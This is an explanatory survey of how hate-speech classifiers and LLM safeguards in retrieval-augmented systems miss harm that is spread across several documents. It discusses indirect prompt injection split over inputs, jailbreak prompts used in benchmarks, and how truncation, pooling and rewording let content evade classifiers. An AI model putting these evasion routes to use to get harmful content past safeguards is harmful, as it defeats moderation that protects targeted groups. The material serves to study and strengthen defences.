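# How hate-speech classifiers and LLM safeguards handle harmful content spread across several documents

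## What moderation classifiers read, and how harm can be spread over documents

Content moderation means finding and limiting harmful text, such as hate speech or threats. Platforms automate much of it with classifiers, models that read a text and return a label. A hate-speech classifier labels a text as hateful or not, and is usually trained on social-media posts that people have labelled. An LLM safeguard is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, used to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe under a list of harms. Papers also call it a guardrail or a guard model.

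Developers built most of these classifiers to judge one message at a time, but many applications of language models work from several documents at once. They search a collection, gather passages and give them to the model along with the user's question. Several documents together can convey harmful content that none of them states alone. Whether a classifier can catch it depends first on which text the classifier receives.

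### From documents to an answer

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to a language model together with the query. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) divide this process into two phases in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*. In the first phase, before users send any queries, the system cuts its documents into chunks, pieces small enough to store and retrieve separately. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and a database stores the vectors.

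In the second phase, the same embedding model turns a query into a vector, and the retriever picks the *k* chunks whose vectors lie nearest to it. The system joins these chunks and the query into one text, the combined input, and the language model writes its response from that text. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, write these steps as functions. A retriever maps a query *x* to documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, a joining function *T* produces the combined input *T*(*x*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ), and the model generates a response *y* from it.

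Joining the retrieved passages is simple. The system in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) joins the top five chunks in document order and inserts them into a short template with an instruction for GPT-5 to answer from the context. Some systems label each passage with its source and date, but the model still receives one continuous text, regardless of who wrote each part.

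Chunks can be very short. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers sizes from 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) without overlap, and records whether the correct answer survived the cutting at each size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends small overlaps between neighbouring chunks to preserve context. She and colleagues used larger units, runs of Wikipedia paragraphs with at least 1,000 characters. Even a single web page may therefore reach a classifier in several pieces, and the cuts can split a harmful passage or separate a quotation from the sentence that condemns it.

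Kim and colleagues give a harmless example of why RAG systems combine retrieved chunks. A user asks by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The retriever returns one chunk that puts revenue at $8 million in 2023, another that puts it at $10 million in 2024, and an irrelevant third about the company's headquarters. The system answers 25%, a figure that appears in neither of the first two chunks and that the model calculated from both. RAG is meant to combine information this way, and the mechanism isn't limited to finance.

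### Where a classifier can stand

An operator can place a classifier at four points along this path.

| Position | What the classifier reads | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The user's question *x* | The documents and the response |
| Single document | One document or chunk *d*ᵢ | The other documents, and usually the question |
| Combined input | The joined text *T*(*x*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ) | The response |
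| Response | The response *y*, usually with the question | The documents, unless the operator adds them |

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for attaching such checks to LLM applications, supports most of them. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows a check on the user's input, a second check that can filter or alter retrieved text before it enters the prompt, and a third on the response. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists document filtering and chunk validation as common uses of the retrieval check, which suggests that it examines pieces one at a time, and describes input and output checks as the most common types. She et al. also treat input and output checks as the normal setup, in which the safeguard receives the query, or the query and the response, but never the documents. Harmful content in the documents then reaches a classifier only if the model carries it into its answer.

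If the operator wants the documents checked, a per-document filter takes little computation. It scores each document alone and blocks the input if any score passes a threshold. It can run once, when a document enters the database, and the operator can store the result. Checking every combination in advance is impractical, because even 100 chunks form more than 75 million different sets of five. A check on the combined input therefore has to wait for the query, and it delays every answer. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current LLM safeguards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor for usable speed; on an ordinary processor, a verdict takes on the order of seconds.

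### How a classifier reaches a verdict

To build a hate-speech classifier, people first read posts and mark the hateful ones. Training adjusts the model until its output on those posts matches the marks as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new text a score. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the common construction, though its classifiers guard LLMs rather than social networks. A network reads the text, a small classification head on top outputs a number *z*, and a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1.

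Someone has to set a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a verdict. A harmful text that scores below the threshold is a false negative, and a harmless text that scores at or above it is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes two ways to choose it. One maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful texts caught) and specificity (the share of harmless texts let through). The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, however many false positives that produces. This guarantees that the classifier catches every harmful example in the sample, but not that it catches other harmful texts.

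A moderation system can have more than two outcomes. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which includes a small classifier for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt whose unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review if its most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows the rest. Its developers chose these values using 348 examples set aside for the purpose, and provide an alternative threshold of 0.35 for operators who would accept more false alarms to catch more unsafe prompts. Values chosen this way suit texts that resemble the examples, so they may not suit five joined documents and a question, which are rather different from a single prompt.

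An LLM safeguard also produces a score that is compared with a threshold, but it works from written instructions. The *Distillation Recipe* paper credits Llama Guard, Meta's 2023 safeguard, with the pattern of giving an LLM a list of harms in its prompt and having it answer "safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated. Because the list is ordinary text, an operator can replace it with another. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes with 28 categories under 9 headings, which operators can extend, narrow or redefine while the system runs.

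*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM's family of safeguards works. The prompt tells the model that it is a safety agent, presents the message, defines one risk, and asks whether the message is harmful under that definition. The model must answer "Yes" or "No". Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the system can compute a score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For part of the training data, three people judged each of 7,000 prompt–response pairs. The team combined their votes in two ways, counting a prompt as unsafe if at least two people said so or if only one did, so the label for a borderline text can depend on which rule is used.

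Granite Guardian can also take retrieved documents as input. It then checks whether the documents are relevant to the query and whether the response is based on them. These checks guard against invented answers, not harmful ones, so a response that faithfully repeats a hateful document would pass the second check.

The list of harms affects how many messages a safeguard misses or wrongly flags. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama Guard 3 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test messages, with a cut-off of 0.5. When any category of harm counted as a hit, the safeguard missed 253 of the 2,563 hateful messages and wrongly flagged 61 of the 1,165 harmless ones. When only its hate-speech category counted, it missed 494 and wrongly flagged 31.

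### Four cases to keep apart

The simplest case is a hidden passage, a complete harmful text surrounded by harmless text, such as a hateful paragraph in the fourth of five retrieved documents. A per-document filter has a fair chance of catching it if no chunk boundary splits the paragraph, because all the harmful content is in one place. A classifier that reads the combined input has a harder task, since the paragraph may make up only a few per cent of the input.

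Compositional harm arises only when two or more parts are read together, none of which is harmful enough to block alone. Suppose one document says that the Varn, an invented ethnic group, live in the lower town, and another says that everyone in the lower town should be driven out. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines hate speech as attacks on individuals or groups based on protected characteristics such as race, gender or religion, so hate speech requires both a protected target and hostility towards it. The first document names a protected group but expresses no hostility, and could come from a school geography book. The second is hostile towards the residents of a district, but where people live is not one of the characteristics in that definition. Together, the documents imply that the Varn should be driven out.

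The example is deliberately simple so that it can support a proof about every per-document filter, and real pairs will be messier. A safeguard whose list of harms includes threats might well block the second document by itself. The harm would then not be compositional for that safeguard, because one document was enough. Whether a pair's harm is compositional therefore depends on the safeguard's list and threshold as well as on the texts.

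Sun and colleagues study the same structure in posts that pair an image with a text. They label the text, the image and the pair separately as hateful or not, which gives eight possible patterns. In the Varn pattern, two harmless parts make a hateful whole. People find such posts hard to label. On the 8,438 pairs that passed a first quality check, agreement between annotators was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.94 only after further filtering, which included dropping 2,593 pairs for lack of consensus. Language models also wrote captions to fit the harder patterns. The collection therefore shows that the pattern exists and that people can recognise it, but not how often it occurs in ordinary traffic.

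The same labels describe the reverse case, in which a part looks hateful but the whole is acceptable. For example, a newspaper may quote the demand to empty the lower town and condemn it, or a report on abuse may print a slur to explain it. HateCheck includes this case within single messages, as counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. In a RAG system, the condemnation may be in a different chunk or document from the quotation. A per-document filter that blocks the quotation then produces a false positive for much the same reason that it produces a false negative on the Varn, because the context needed to classify the passage correctly is outside the text being checked.

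In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an indirect attack as one in which the attacker alters a document or web page that the model will take in while it runs, whereas in a direct attack the attacker is the user. Indirect attacks are possible because LLMs receive data and instructions through one channel, so a command planted in a retrieved document arrives as more text in the combined input. Developers build separate detectors for these attacks because they are defined by what the text makes the model do, and the text may contain no hateful or violent words.

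The wording of a sentence also doesn't settle whether it is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." The line is a legitimate command if the user has asked the model to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user has asked for a summary, it is content to report and the model should not obey it. A detector given the document without the user's request can't tell which case applies.

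Indirect attacks overlap with the other cases. When an attacker puts the whole instruction into one document, the result is very like a hidden passage. Chang and colleagues also describe attacks that spread complementary parts over several inputs, and warn that defences which inspect inputs independently may miss them because each part can look benign. This is also composition, but it differs from the Varn case because someone has to plant the instruction. The geography book and the rant can end up in a combined input just because a user asked about the lower town.

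### Retrieval as an aid to classification

Hate-speech detection can also use RAG in a way that is easily confused with the above. The classifier retrieves text to help it judge a message, and the retrieved text is not itself being judged. Willats and colleagues propose the Contextual Policy Engine, which stores a written hate-speech policy in chunks, fetches the relevant passages for each message, and asks an LLM whether the message violates them. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) fetches examples instead. Its classifier, built at Meta, receives the prompt along with the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library, each with its label and an explanation. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the token "unsafe".

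This design is attractive because an operator can change the classifier's behaviour by editing documents, without retraining it. On one set of prompts unlike its training data, Class-RAG's score on a measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.229 to 0.791 after Chen and colleagues added new examples to its library. Some of those examples came from another portion of the same set, so the gain shows more about how well the system uses examples similar to a prompt than about how it handles unfamiliar prompts.

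Willats and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the Policy Engine, extended HateCheck to three groups that hate-speech policies often leave out: Trump voters, furries (a subculture built around animal characters) and homeless people. They added the groups to their own policy but changed nothing in the rival systems, so the comparison was uneven. The Policy Engine's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, fell from 0.988 on the original groups to 0.972 on the new ones. Llama Guard's fell from 0.887 to 0.420 with only its hate category counted. The paper attributes the gap to users of the other systems being unable to adjust who is protected, but this seems inconsistent with Llama Guard's design, which includes the list of harms in the prompt. The result does support the claim that a verdict of hate speech depends on a list of protected groups. A safeguard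 with no information about the Varn may miss an attack on them even when one sentence contains all of it.

Both teams tested their systems on one message at a time, so their results do not apply to a combined input. Edits to the fetched text can also have side effects. When Willats and colleagues removed furries from the protected list, the Policy Engine correctly stopped flagging attacks on furries, but its detection rate for attacks on Trump voters, who were still protected, fell from 94% to 86%.

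## What follows from scoring each document separately

A per-document filter rests on the assumption that a set of documents is harmful only when at least one of them is harmful alone. Some of the filter's limits follow from this assumption by logic or simple arithmetic, so a better-trained classifier doesn't remove them.

### The assumption that one harmful member makes a harmful set

Multiple-instance learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with labelled sets whose members have no labels of their own. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) survey it in *Multiple Instance Learning*. Under what they call the standard assumption, a set is positive if at least one member is positive, and negative if every member is negative. For documents, write *y*ᵢ = 1 if document *i* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *Y* for the label of the whole set. The assumption is then

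*Y* = max(*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ).

Hidden passages fit this well, because one harmful paragraph makes the whole set harmful.

Other sets can't be classified from a single item. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of sorting pictures of deserts, seas and beaches. Deserts contain patches of sand, seas contain patches of water, and beaches contain both, so no single patch identifies a beach. In their other example, a traffic jam, each car counts as evidence but one car is not enough. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) defines the two conditions. Under a presence-based assumption, every required concept must occur at least once in the set, and under a threshold-based assumption, each must occur at least a given number of times.

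Database security researchers faced the same problem long before language models. *Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) describes the "aggregation problem", in which a collection needs more protection than any item in it. The standard example is the CIA's telephone directory, which is classified as a whole although a single entry matters little. The harm accumulates, as in the traffic jam. The paper distinguishes this from joining several databases to create records that none of them held, which is much closer to the Varn case.

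Compositional harm contradicts the standard assumption because each part is harmless on its own (every *y*ᵢ is 0) but the whole is harmful (*Y* is 1). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of videos with this property for *Distributed Implicit Harm*. People judged 96.25% of a sample harmful when they watched the videos whole, but 2.5% when they saw only the separated components.

### Four documents and one threshold

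*CST* (2026), which deals with moderating online discussions, gives the example of the reply "I agree." It means opposite things after a call for exclusion and after an objection, yet a classifier that reads only the reply must give it the same score both times. A filter might still catch the exchange by blocking the call for exclusion. Four short documents about the Varn, the invented ethnic group from the earlier example, close off that escape:

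- A1: The Varn live in the lower town.
- A0: The Varn live in the upper town.
- B1: Everyone in the lower town should be driven out.
- B0: Everyone in the upper town should be driven out.

A retriever returns one A document and one B document. Together, they call for driving out the Varn only if both name the same part of town.

| | B1 (lower town) | B0 (upper town) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (Varn in lower town) | Targets the Varn | Does not |
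| A0 (Varn in upper town) | Does not | Targets the Varn |

Suppose a per-document filter correctly passes the two pairs that don't target the Varn, A1 with B0 and A0 with B1. All four documents must then score below the threshold, so the filter also passes A1 with B1 and A0 with B0, which do target the Varn. This holds however the classifier scores each document and wherever the operator sets the threshold.

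If the filter blocks A1 and B0 but passes A0 and B1, it catches both harmful pairs and wrongly blocks only A1 with B0. It gets three of the four pairs right, which is the best any per-document filter can do here. However, it would block the statement that the Varn live in the lower town and allow the same statement about the upper town, a rule nobody would choose on purpose. A filter that scores A0 and A1 the same, and B0 and B1 the same, treats all four pairs alike and gets exactly two right.

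It might seem that adding the scores would help, since two slightly suspicious documents could then exceed a threshold together. Write *s*(*d*) for the score of document *d*, and *t* for the threshold on the total. The two harmful pairs contain the same four documents as the two other pairs, so

[*s*(A1) + *s*(B1)] + [*s*(A0) + *s*(B0)] = [*s*(A1) + *s*(B0)] + [*s*(A0) + *s*(B1)].

If both harmful pairs reach *t*, the left side is at least 2*t*. If both of the other pairs stay below *t*, the right side is less than 2*t*. The two sides are equal, so these two conditions can't both hold.

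Adding is one example of a pooling rule, which combines the scores of several documents or chunks into one score. The same argument applies to most pooling rules in use. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) compares the maximum, the plain average, two "softmax" averages that give larger scores more weight, and an attention average whose weights the network learns. Taking the maximum is equivalent to filtering each document separately. For the averages, let *w*ᵢ be the weight of document *i* before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. A weighted average reaches *t* exactly when the sum of *w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *t*) over all documents is at least zero. If each weight depends only on its own document, every document contributes a fixed amount to that sum, so the rule fails on the four pairs just as plain addition does.

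*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on memes in which a harmless caption and a harmless picture are hateful together. The paper's example, which is mean but not hateful, puts the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. For the hateful memes, the researchers looked for "benign confounders", which are minimal replacements of the picture or the caption that make the meme harmless. In the skunk example, the picture could be replaced with one of roses, or the caption with a remark that skunks have a particular smell. A filter that scores picture and caption separately and passes both confounders has passed the skunk picture and the original caption, so it also passes the original meme.

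Adding separate scores can still work for the skunk example, because only one combination is mean. If the skunk and the compliment score 0.5 each, their replacements score 0, and the threshold is 1, only the mean combination reaches the threshold. Adding scores fails on the Varn example only because that example has a second harmful pair.

On the test set, half of which was hateful, averaging a picture score and a caption score gave 63.2% accuracy, hardly better than the 62.8% from the caption alone. The best model that processed the two jointly reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. The models date from 2020, so these figures are not a guide to current performance. They do illustrate that reading the picture and caption jointly makes a correct answer possible but not necessarily likely.

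### What the proof leaves open

The proof requires that each document's score not depend on the other documents. Showing the classifier the user's question with each document usually doesn't change this, because the four scores are still fixed for any given question. The exception is a question that supplies one part of the harmful message. For example, if a user writes that the Varn live in the lower town and asks what should happen there, a classifier that receives this question with B1 has both halves of the message.

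The proof also assumes that the two mismatched pairs are acceptable, which they wouldn't be under a policy that forbids any call for mass expulsion.

Scoring pieces separately can also miss harm that depends on their order. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that a video filter which scores each frame separately and takes the maximum gives a clip the same score as any reshuffling of its frames. If the clip is harmful only because of the order of events, a threshold that accepts a harmless reshuffling also accepts the clip. The same is true of a checker that turns each frame into a list of features and combines the lists without regard to order. They call both results elementary and note that the proof doesn't cover models that encode each frame's position. In text, if a page had one list headed "Demands we reject" and another headed "Demands we support",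 moving a chunk from one list to the other would reverse its meaning without changing any pooled score.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a more general version for software agents. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if the result requires one capability from each. Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and grants that the counterexample is minimal and that the mathematics was known from older work in logic and security. The analogy with documents fails in two ways. A program can quickly work out everything that a set of capabilities makes possible once someone has listed how capabilities combine, but no such list exists for sentences. An unsafe set of capabilities in Spera's model also stays unsafe whatever is added to it, whereas adding a third document that quotes and condemns the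 demand can make a set of documents acceptable. An operator who stored a list of forbidden pairs would therefore block some of the reporting about them.

The proof doesn't apply to a classifier that reads both documents together, such as an LLM safeguard on the combined input. It can compare the part of town in one document with the part of town in the other, which is the information that separate scores discard. Checking the response may be even easier if the model has already combined the two documents and written that the Varn should be driven out, because the harm is then complete in one text. If the model only repeats both statements and leaves the inference to the reader, the check has to make the connection itself.

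As a middle way, a system can process each document separately but keep more than one number for it. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) distinguish between scoring every part and then pooling the scores, and pooling lists of features and then scoring once. They study the detection of false statements in chatbot answers, where the parts are tokens, but a small version of their design sorts the Varn pairs correctly. In this version, A1 and B0 have the feature list (1, 0), and A0 and B1 have the list (0, 1). For each pair, the system takes the larger value in each position and adds the two results. Both harmful pairs produce (1, 1), for a total of 2. The harmless pairs produce (1, 0) for A1 and B0 and (0, 1) for A0 and B1, each with a total of 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the harmful pairs from the harmless ones.

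The main problem is therefore reducing each document to a single harm score, rather than processing the documents separately. *Magnet* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who collect the pieces of something harmful over many sessions with a chatbot. A login page or a snippet of code for sending email is not incriminating until it is combined with the right other piece, so the paper recommends that a detector track many kinds of capability at once instead of a single harm score. It is unclear whether this scales to hate speech. Two features are enough for one invented group and two parts of one town, but a real system would need features for every group and every indirect way of referring to it, and would have to learn them from examples.

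### Pooling rules compared

The choice of pooling rule matters for hidden passages as well, and here the rules differ a great deal. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, compare the maximum with a rule called noisy-OR. Noisy-OR treats each score *p*ᵢ as the probability that chunk *i* is harmful, and computes the probability that at least one chunk is:

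1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

For *n* chunks with the same score *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies three rules to four sets of scores.

| Scores of the chunks | Maximum | Mean | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.95, nine at 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.113 | 0.96 |
| Ten at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Ten at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 130 at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Taking the mean of the chunk scores almost hides the harmful passage. One chunk at 0.95 and nine harmless ones at 0.02 have a mean of 0.11, lower than that of ten mildly edgy chunks at 0.12, so a threshold low enough to catch the passage also blocks many harmless inputs. With 99 harmless chunks instead of nine, the mean falls to 0.029. This is the purest form of dilution, the loss of detection as the harmful share of an input shrinks. Classifiers that read a long text in one go may lose the signal in other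 ways, and measuring this takes experiments. Averages that favour large scores fall between the mean and the maximum. For the first set of scores, weighting each score by itself gives 0.80, and weighting it by its exponential gives 0.22.

Dilution can affect training too. Fujikawa and Sato prove that if only *s* of a text's *T* tokens carry any signal, the squared size of the training update is larger under max pooling than under mean pooling, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to (*T*/*s*)². This relies on the strong assumption that the remaining tokens contribute nothing. Max pooling has its own weakness in training, because only the highest-scoring part of each example receives a correction. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* reports that in an earlier study of sound recordings, mean pooling did better than max pooling, even though it seems to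 contradict the standard assumption of multiple instance learning.

Noisy-OR is the only rule in the table that responds to accumulation. Ten independent chances of 10% make a 65% chance that something is wrong, which the maximum ignores. But noisy-OR treats every score as independent evidence. If five websites carry copies of one borderline sentence that a classifier scores at 0.3, noisy-OR returns 0.83, although the five copies hold no more evidence than one. Wang and colleagues saw this problem in audio, where neighbouring frames resemble each other, and the last row of the table comes from their speech experiment. They conclude that the rule suits only small sets. Five retrieved chunks might be few enough, but a long report cut into 130 pieces would be too many.

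They also found that a system can judge a whole recording well but its parts poorly. In a test on ten-second recordings, the maximum and noisy-OR rules were about equally good at deciding which sounds a recording contained, with F1 scores of 50.1% and 49.6%. But the system trained with noisy-OR gave individual frames such low scores that it couldn't show where a sound occurred. A moderation system with the same fault could block an answer without being able to identify which chunk the operator should remove.

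None of these choices helps with the Varn. If both A documents score 0.02 and both B documents score 0.30, all four pairs have the same maximum (0.30), mean (0.16) and noisy-OR score (0.31).

### False alarms, combinations and short inputs

Taking the maximum chunk score makes false positives add up, because a mistake on one chunk is enough to block the whole input. This is a drawback of what otherwise seems the sensible choice for hidden passages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it wrongly blocks 9.6% of inputs made of ten harmless chunks (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Correlation between errors can lower that rate to 1% at best, if errors always hit all ten chunks together, and the rate would be 10% if no two errors ever fell in the same input. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which misclassifying 1% of the members of every negative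 set makes the classifier wrong about every one of those sets.

A false-positive rate of 1% per chunk is also an optimistic assumption. Llama Guard 3's rate on HateCheck, with every category of harm counted, was 5.2%, and at that rate ten independent chunks would produce at least one false alarm about 42% of the time. HateCheck's harmless messages are deliberately tricky, so the rate on ordinary web text should be lower. An operator who wants no more than 1% of harmless ten-chunk inputs blocked needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per chunk. Reaching that with the same classifier requires a higher threshold, which causes it to miss more harmful passages.

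Checking combinations of documents avoids the limitation shown in the proof but takes much more computation. Ten documents form 45 pairs and 120 triples. An LLM safeguard on an ordinary processor needs seconds for each verdict, so running all 165 checks in a row would take minutes. False positives also increase with the number of checks. At a false-positive rate of 1% per pair, 45 independent checks would raise a false alarm on 36% of harmless inputs, though the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since each document appears in nine pairs. Checking only pairs also misses harm that needs three documents. For example, one document might say that the Varn live in the lower town, another that the lower town is everything below the mill, and a third that everyone below the mill should be driven out.

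A single check on the combined input covers all of these combinations, provided that the classifier can process the whole text. Some can't. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, a small classifier for attacks on language models, processes at most 512 tokens. Five chunks of 140 tokens, the largest size in the range mentioned earlier, total 700 tokens, not counting the question. If the software cuts off the excess at the end, the classifier receives three full chunks, 92 tokens of the fourth and none of the fifth. If A1 is in the first chunk and B1 is in the fifth, the classifier receives only A1 of the two, which is a remark about where the Varn live.

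Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This is a reasonable way to find a hidden passage, though it causes more false alarms. But it also means scoring each segment separately, so the four-document proof applies to segments just as it does to documents. Overlapping the segments partly solves this problem. If a new 512-token segment starts every 256 tokens, any stretch of up to 256 tokens lies whole inside at least one segment, so the classifier processes A1 and B1 together if they are close, but never if they are 600 tokens apart. Whether it can catch the pair then depends on the order in which the system joins the retrieved chunks, which developers normally choose to improve the answers.

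## Tests of hate-speech classifiers on single messages

A classifier that reads the combined input can in principle connect the documents, but it also has to recognise hate speech once it has connected them. Tests on single messages measure this simpler ability and provide a baseline. If a classifier misses a hateful sentence in a short post, it will probably also miss that sentence in five joined documents.

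### Hate speech written by language models

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, tested eight hate-speech classifiers on texts from six language models. They gave each model six requests about each of 34 identity groups, three for negative remarks and three for positive or neutral ones. They made each request three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get round a model's training to refuse. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 11,016 responses, and a third settled disagreements. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. The median text from the full set of models had 50 words, so most would fit in one or two small chunks.

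In the table, precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. The last column gives results on posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1, all generated texts | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 | F1, human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
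| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.724 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
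| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

TweetHate, one of the two best classifiers, misses 19% of the hateful texts, and its precision implies that it wrongly flags about 8.5% of the harmless ones. Moderation, the other, misses only 10% but wrongly flags almost 19%. If an operator split each input into ten chunks and blocked it when Moderation flagged any of them, the operator would block almost nine in ten inputs made up of harmless texts like these, assuming the errors were independent. Ordinary web pages should cause fewer false alarms, because about half of the harmless texts here came from jailbroken models, whose output often contains swearing.

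Swearing also seems to explain much of the drop in F1 scores between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also wrote a larger share of harmless texts, which gives false alarms more weight in the F1 score. The researchers cite GPT-4's less natural texts and more varied vocabulary as another cause. The drop is therefore weak evidence that more capable models write hate speech that is harder to catch, and better evidence that classifiers confuse profanity with hatred.

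All eight classifiers did worse on human posts than on the generated texts overall, even though developers train most of them on human posts. The last column is probably more relevant for an operator whose documents include forum threads and comment sections.

### What the replication changed

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study and mostly confirmed its results. On the original texts, seven of the eight classifiers had F1 scores within about 0.03 of their earlier ones. The eighth, Detoxify (Unbiased), rose from 0.730 to 0.811. The original paper didn't state its thresholds, so the replicators used the threshold that gave each classifier its highest F1, which may explain the rise.

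Moving the threshold made little difference to the performance of TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify, but the performance of HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain fell sharply outside a narrow range of thresholds. These two are therefore the riskiest to reuse on joined documents, since even a small shift in their output scores could make a threshold chosen on single posts unsuitable.

Classifiers again scored lower on texts from newer models than on texts from older ones. This time the gap also appeared for TweetHate, which scored 0.909 on texts from GPT-3.5 and 0.746 on texts from GPT-4. Most scores on human posts were lower than before. Perspective fell from 0.679 to 0.484, and TweetHate, still the best classifier, scored 0.663.

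Becker and colleagues also repeated the requests with the six original models and added three more: GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the versions that OpenAI now offers, and the other four in the same versions as before. Even with the jailbreak prompts, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, whereas Mistral-Instruct produced 1,253. The three models' refusals therefore worked, at least against two old jailbreaks, but the new texts can't be used to measure how much hate speech from GPT-5-nano a classifier would miss. For GPT-5-nano, the paper's statement that classifiers still do worse on newer models, including GPT-5, can therefore only concern false alarms.

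Scores on the new texts also need some caution because GPT-5-mini labelled those texts. On the original texts, it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time, and in most of the disagreements it called a harmless text hateful. OpenAI's newer moderation model came first on the new texts with an F1 of 0.891, but OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini, and the two models may share some mistakes.

Both studies also tested deliberate evasion, and found that automated rewording gets most hateful texts past the classifiers they tried.

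### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A classifier can do well on posts like its training data without having learned what makes them hateful. For example, if Muslims are the only group that the training posts compare with terrorists, the classifier might learn that pairing and miss the same comparison when it targets another group. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem.

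U-PLEAD is a set of about 364,000 synthetic posts in which every target appears equally often with every kind of hostile expression. The researchers took the expressions from PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 posts in which annotators had marked the words that name a target, threaten someone, compare people to something subhuman, and so on. A program chose the combinations, and two language models turned them into posts. Many combinations are implausible. The researchers allowed this deliberately, because using only plausible ones would bring back the stereotypes they wanted to remove.

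In the simplest experiment, two copies of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, were trained to mark threats, one on the real posts and the other on a similarly sized sample of the balanced ones. The scores are F1 percentages, calculated over the marked words.

| Training data | Tested on real posts | Tested on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts (PLEAD) | 73.82 | 56.60 |
| Balanced posts (U-PLEAD) | 73.02 | 76.05 |

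The model trained on real posts lost 17 points on the balanced ones, even though every threat in them had occurred in its training data. Most of its errors were hateful posts it failed to flag. For example, it flagged "should be shot" in a direct insult against one group but not in a sentence that reported what some people believe about another. The synthetic style of the test posts is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the model trained on synthetic posts lost only three points when tested on real ones.

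The way PLEAD was labelled may also explain part of this. Its annotators marked only one hostile element per post, even when there were several. A model trained on those labels may have learned to leave a second element unmarked, and many of the balanced posts contain more than one.

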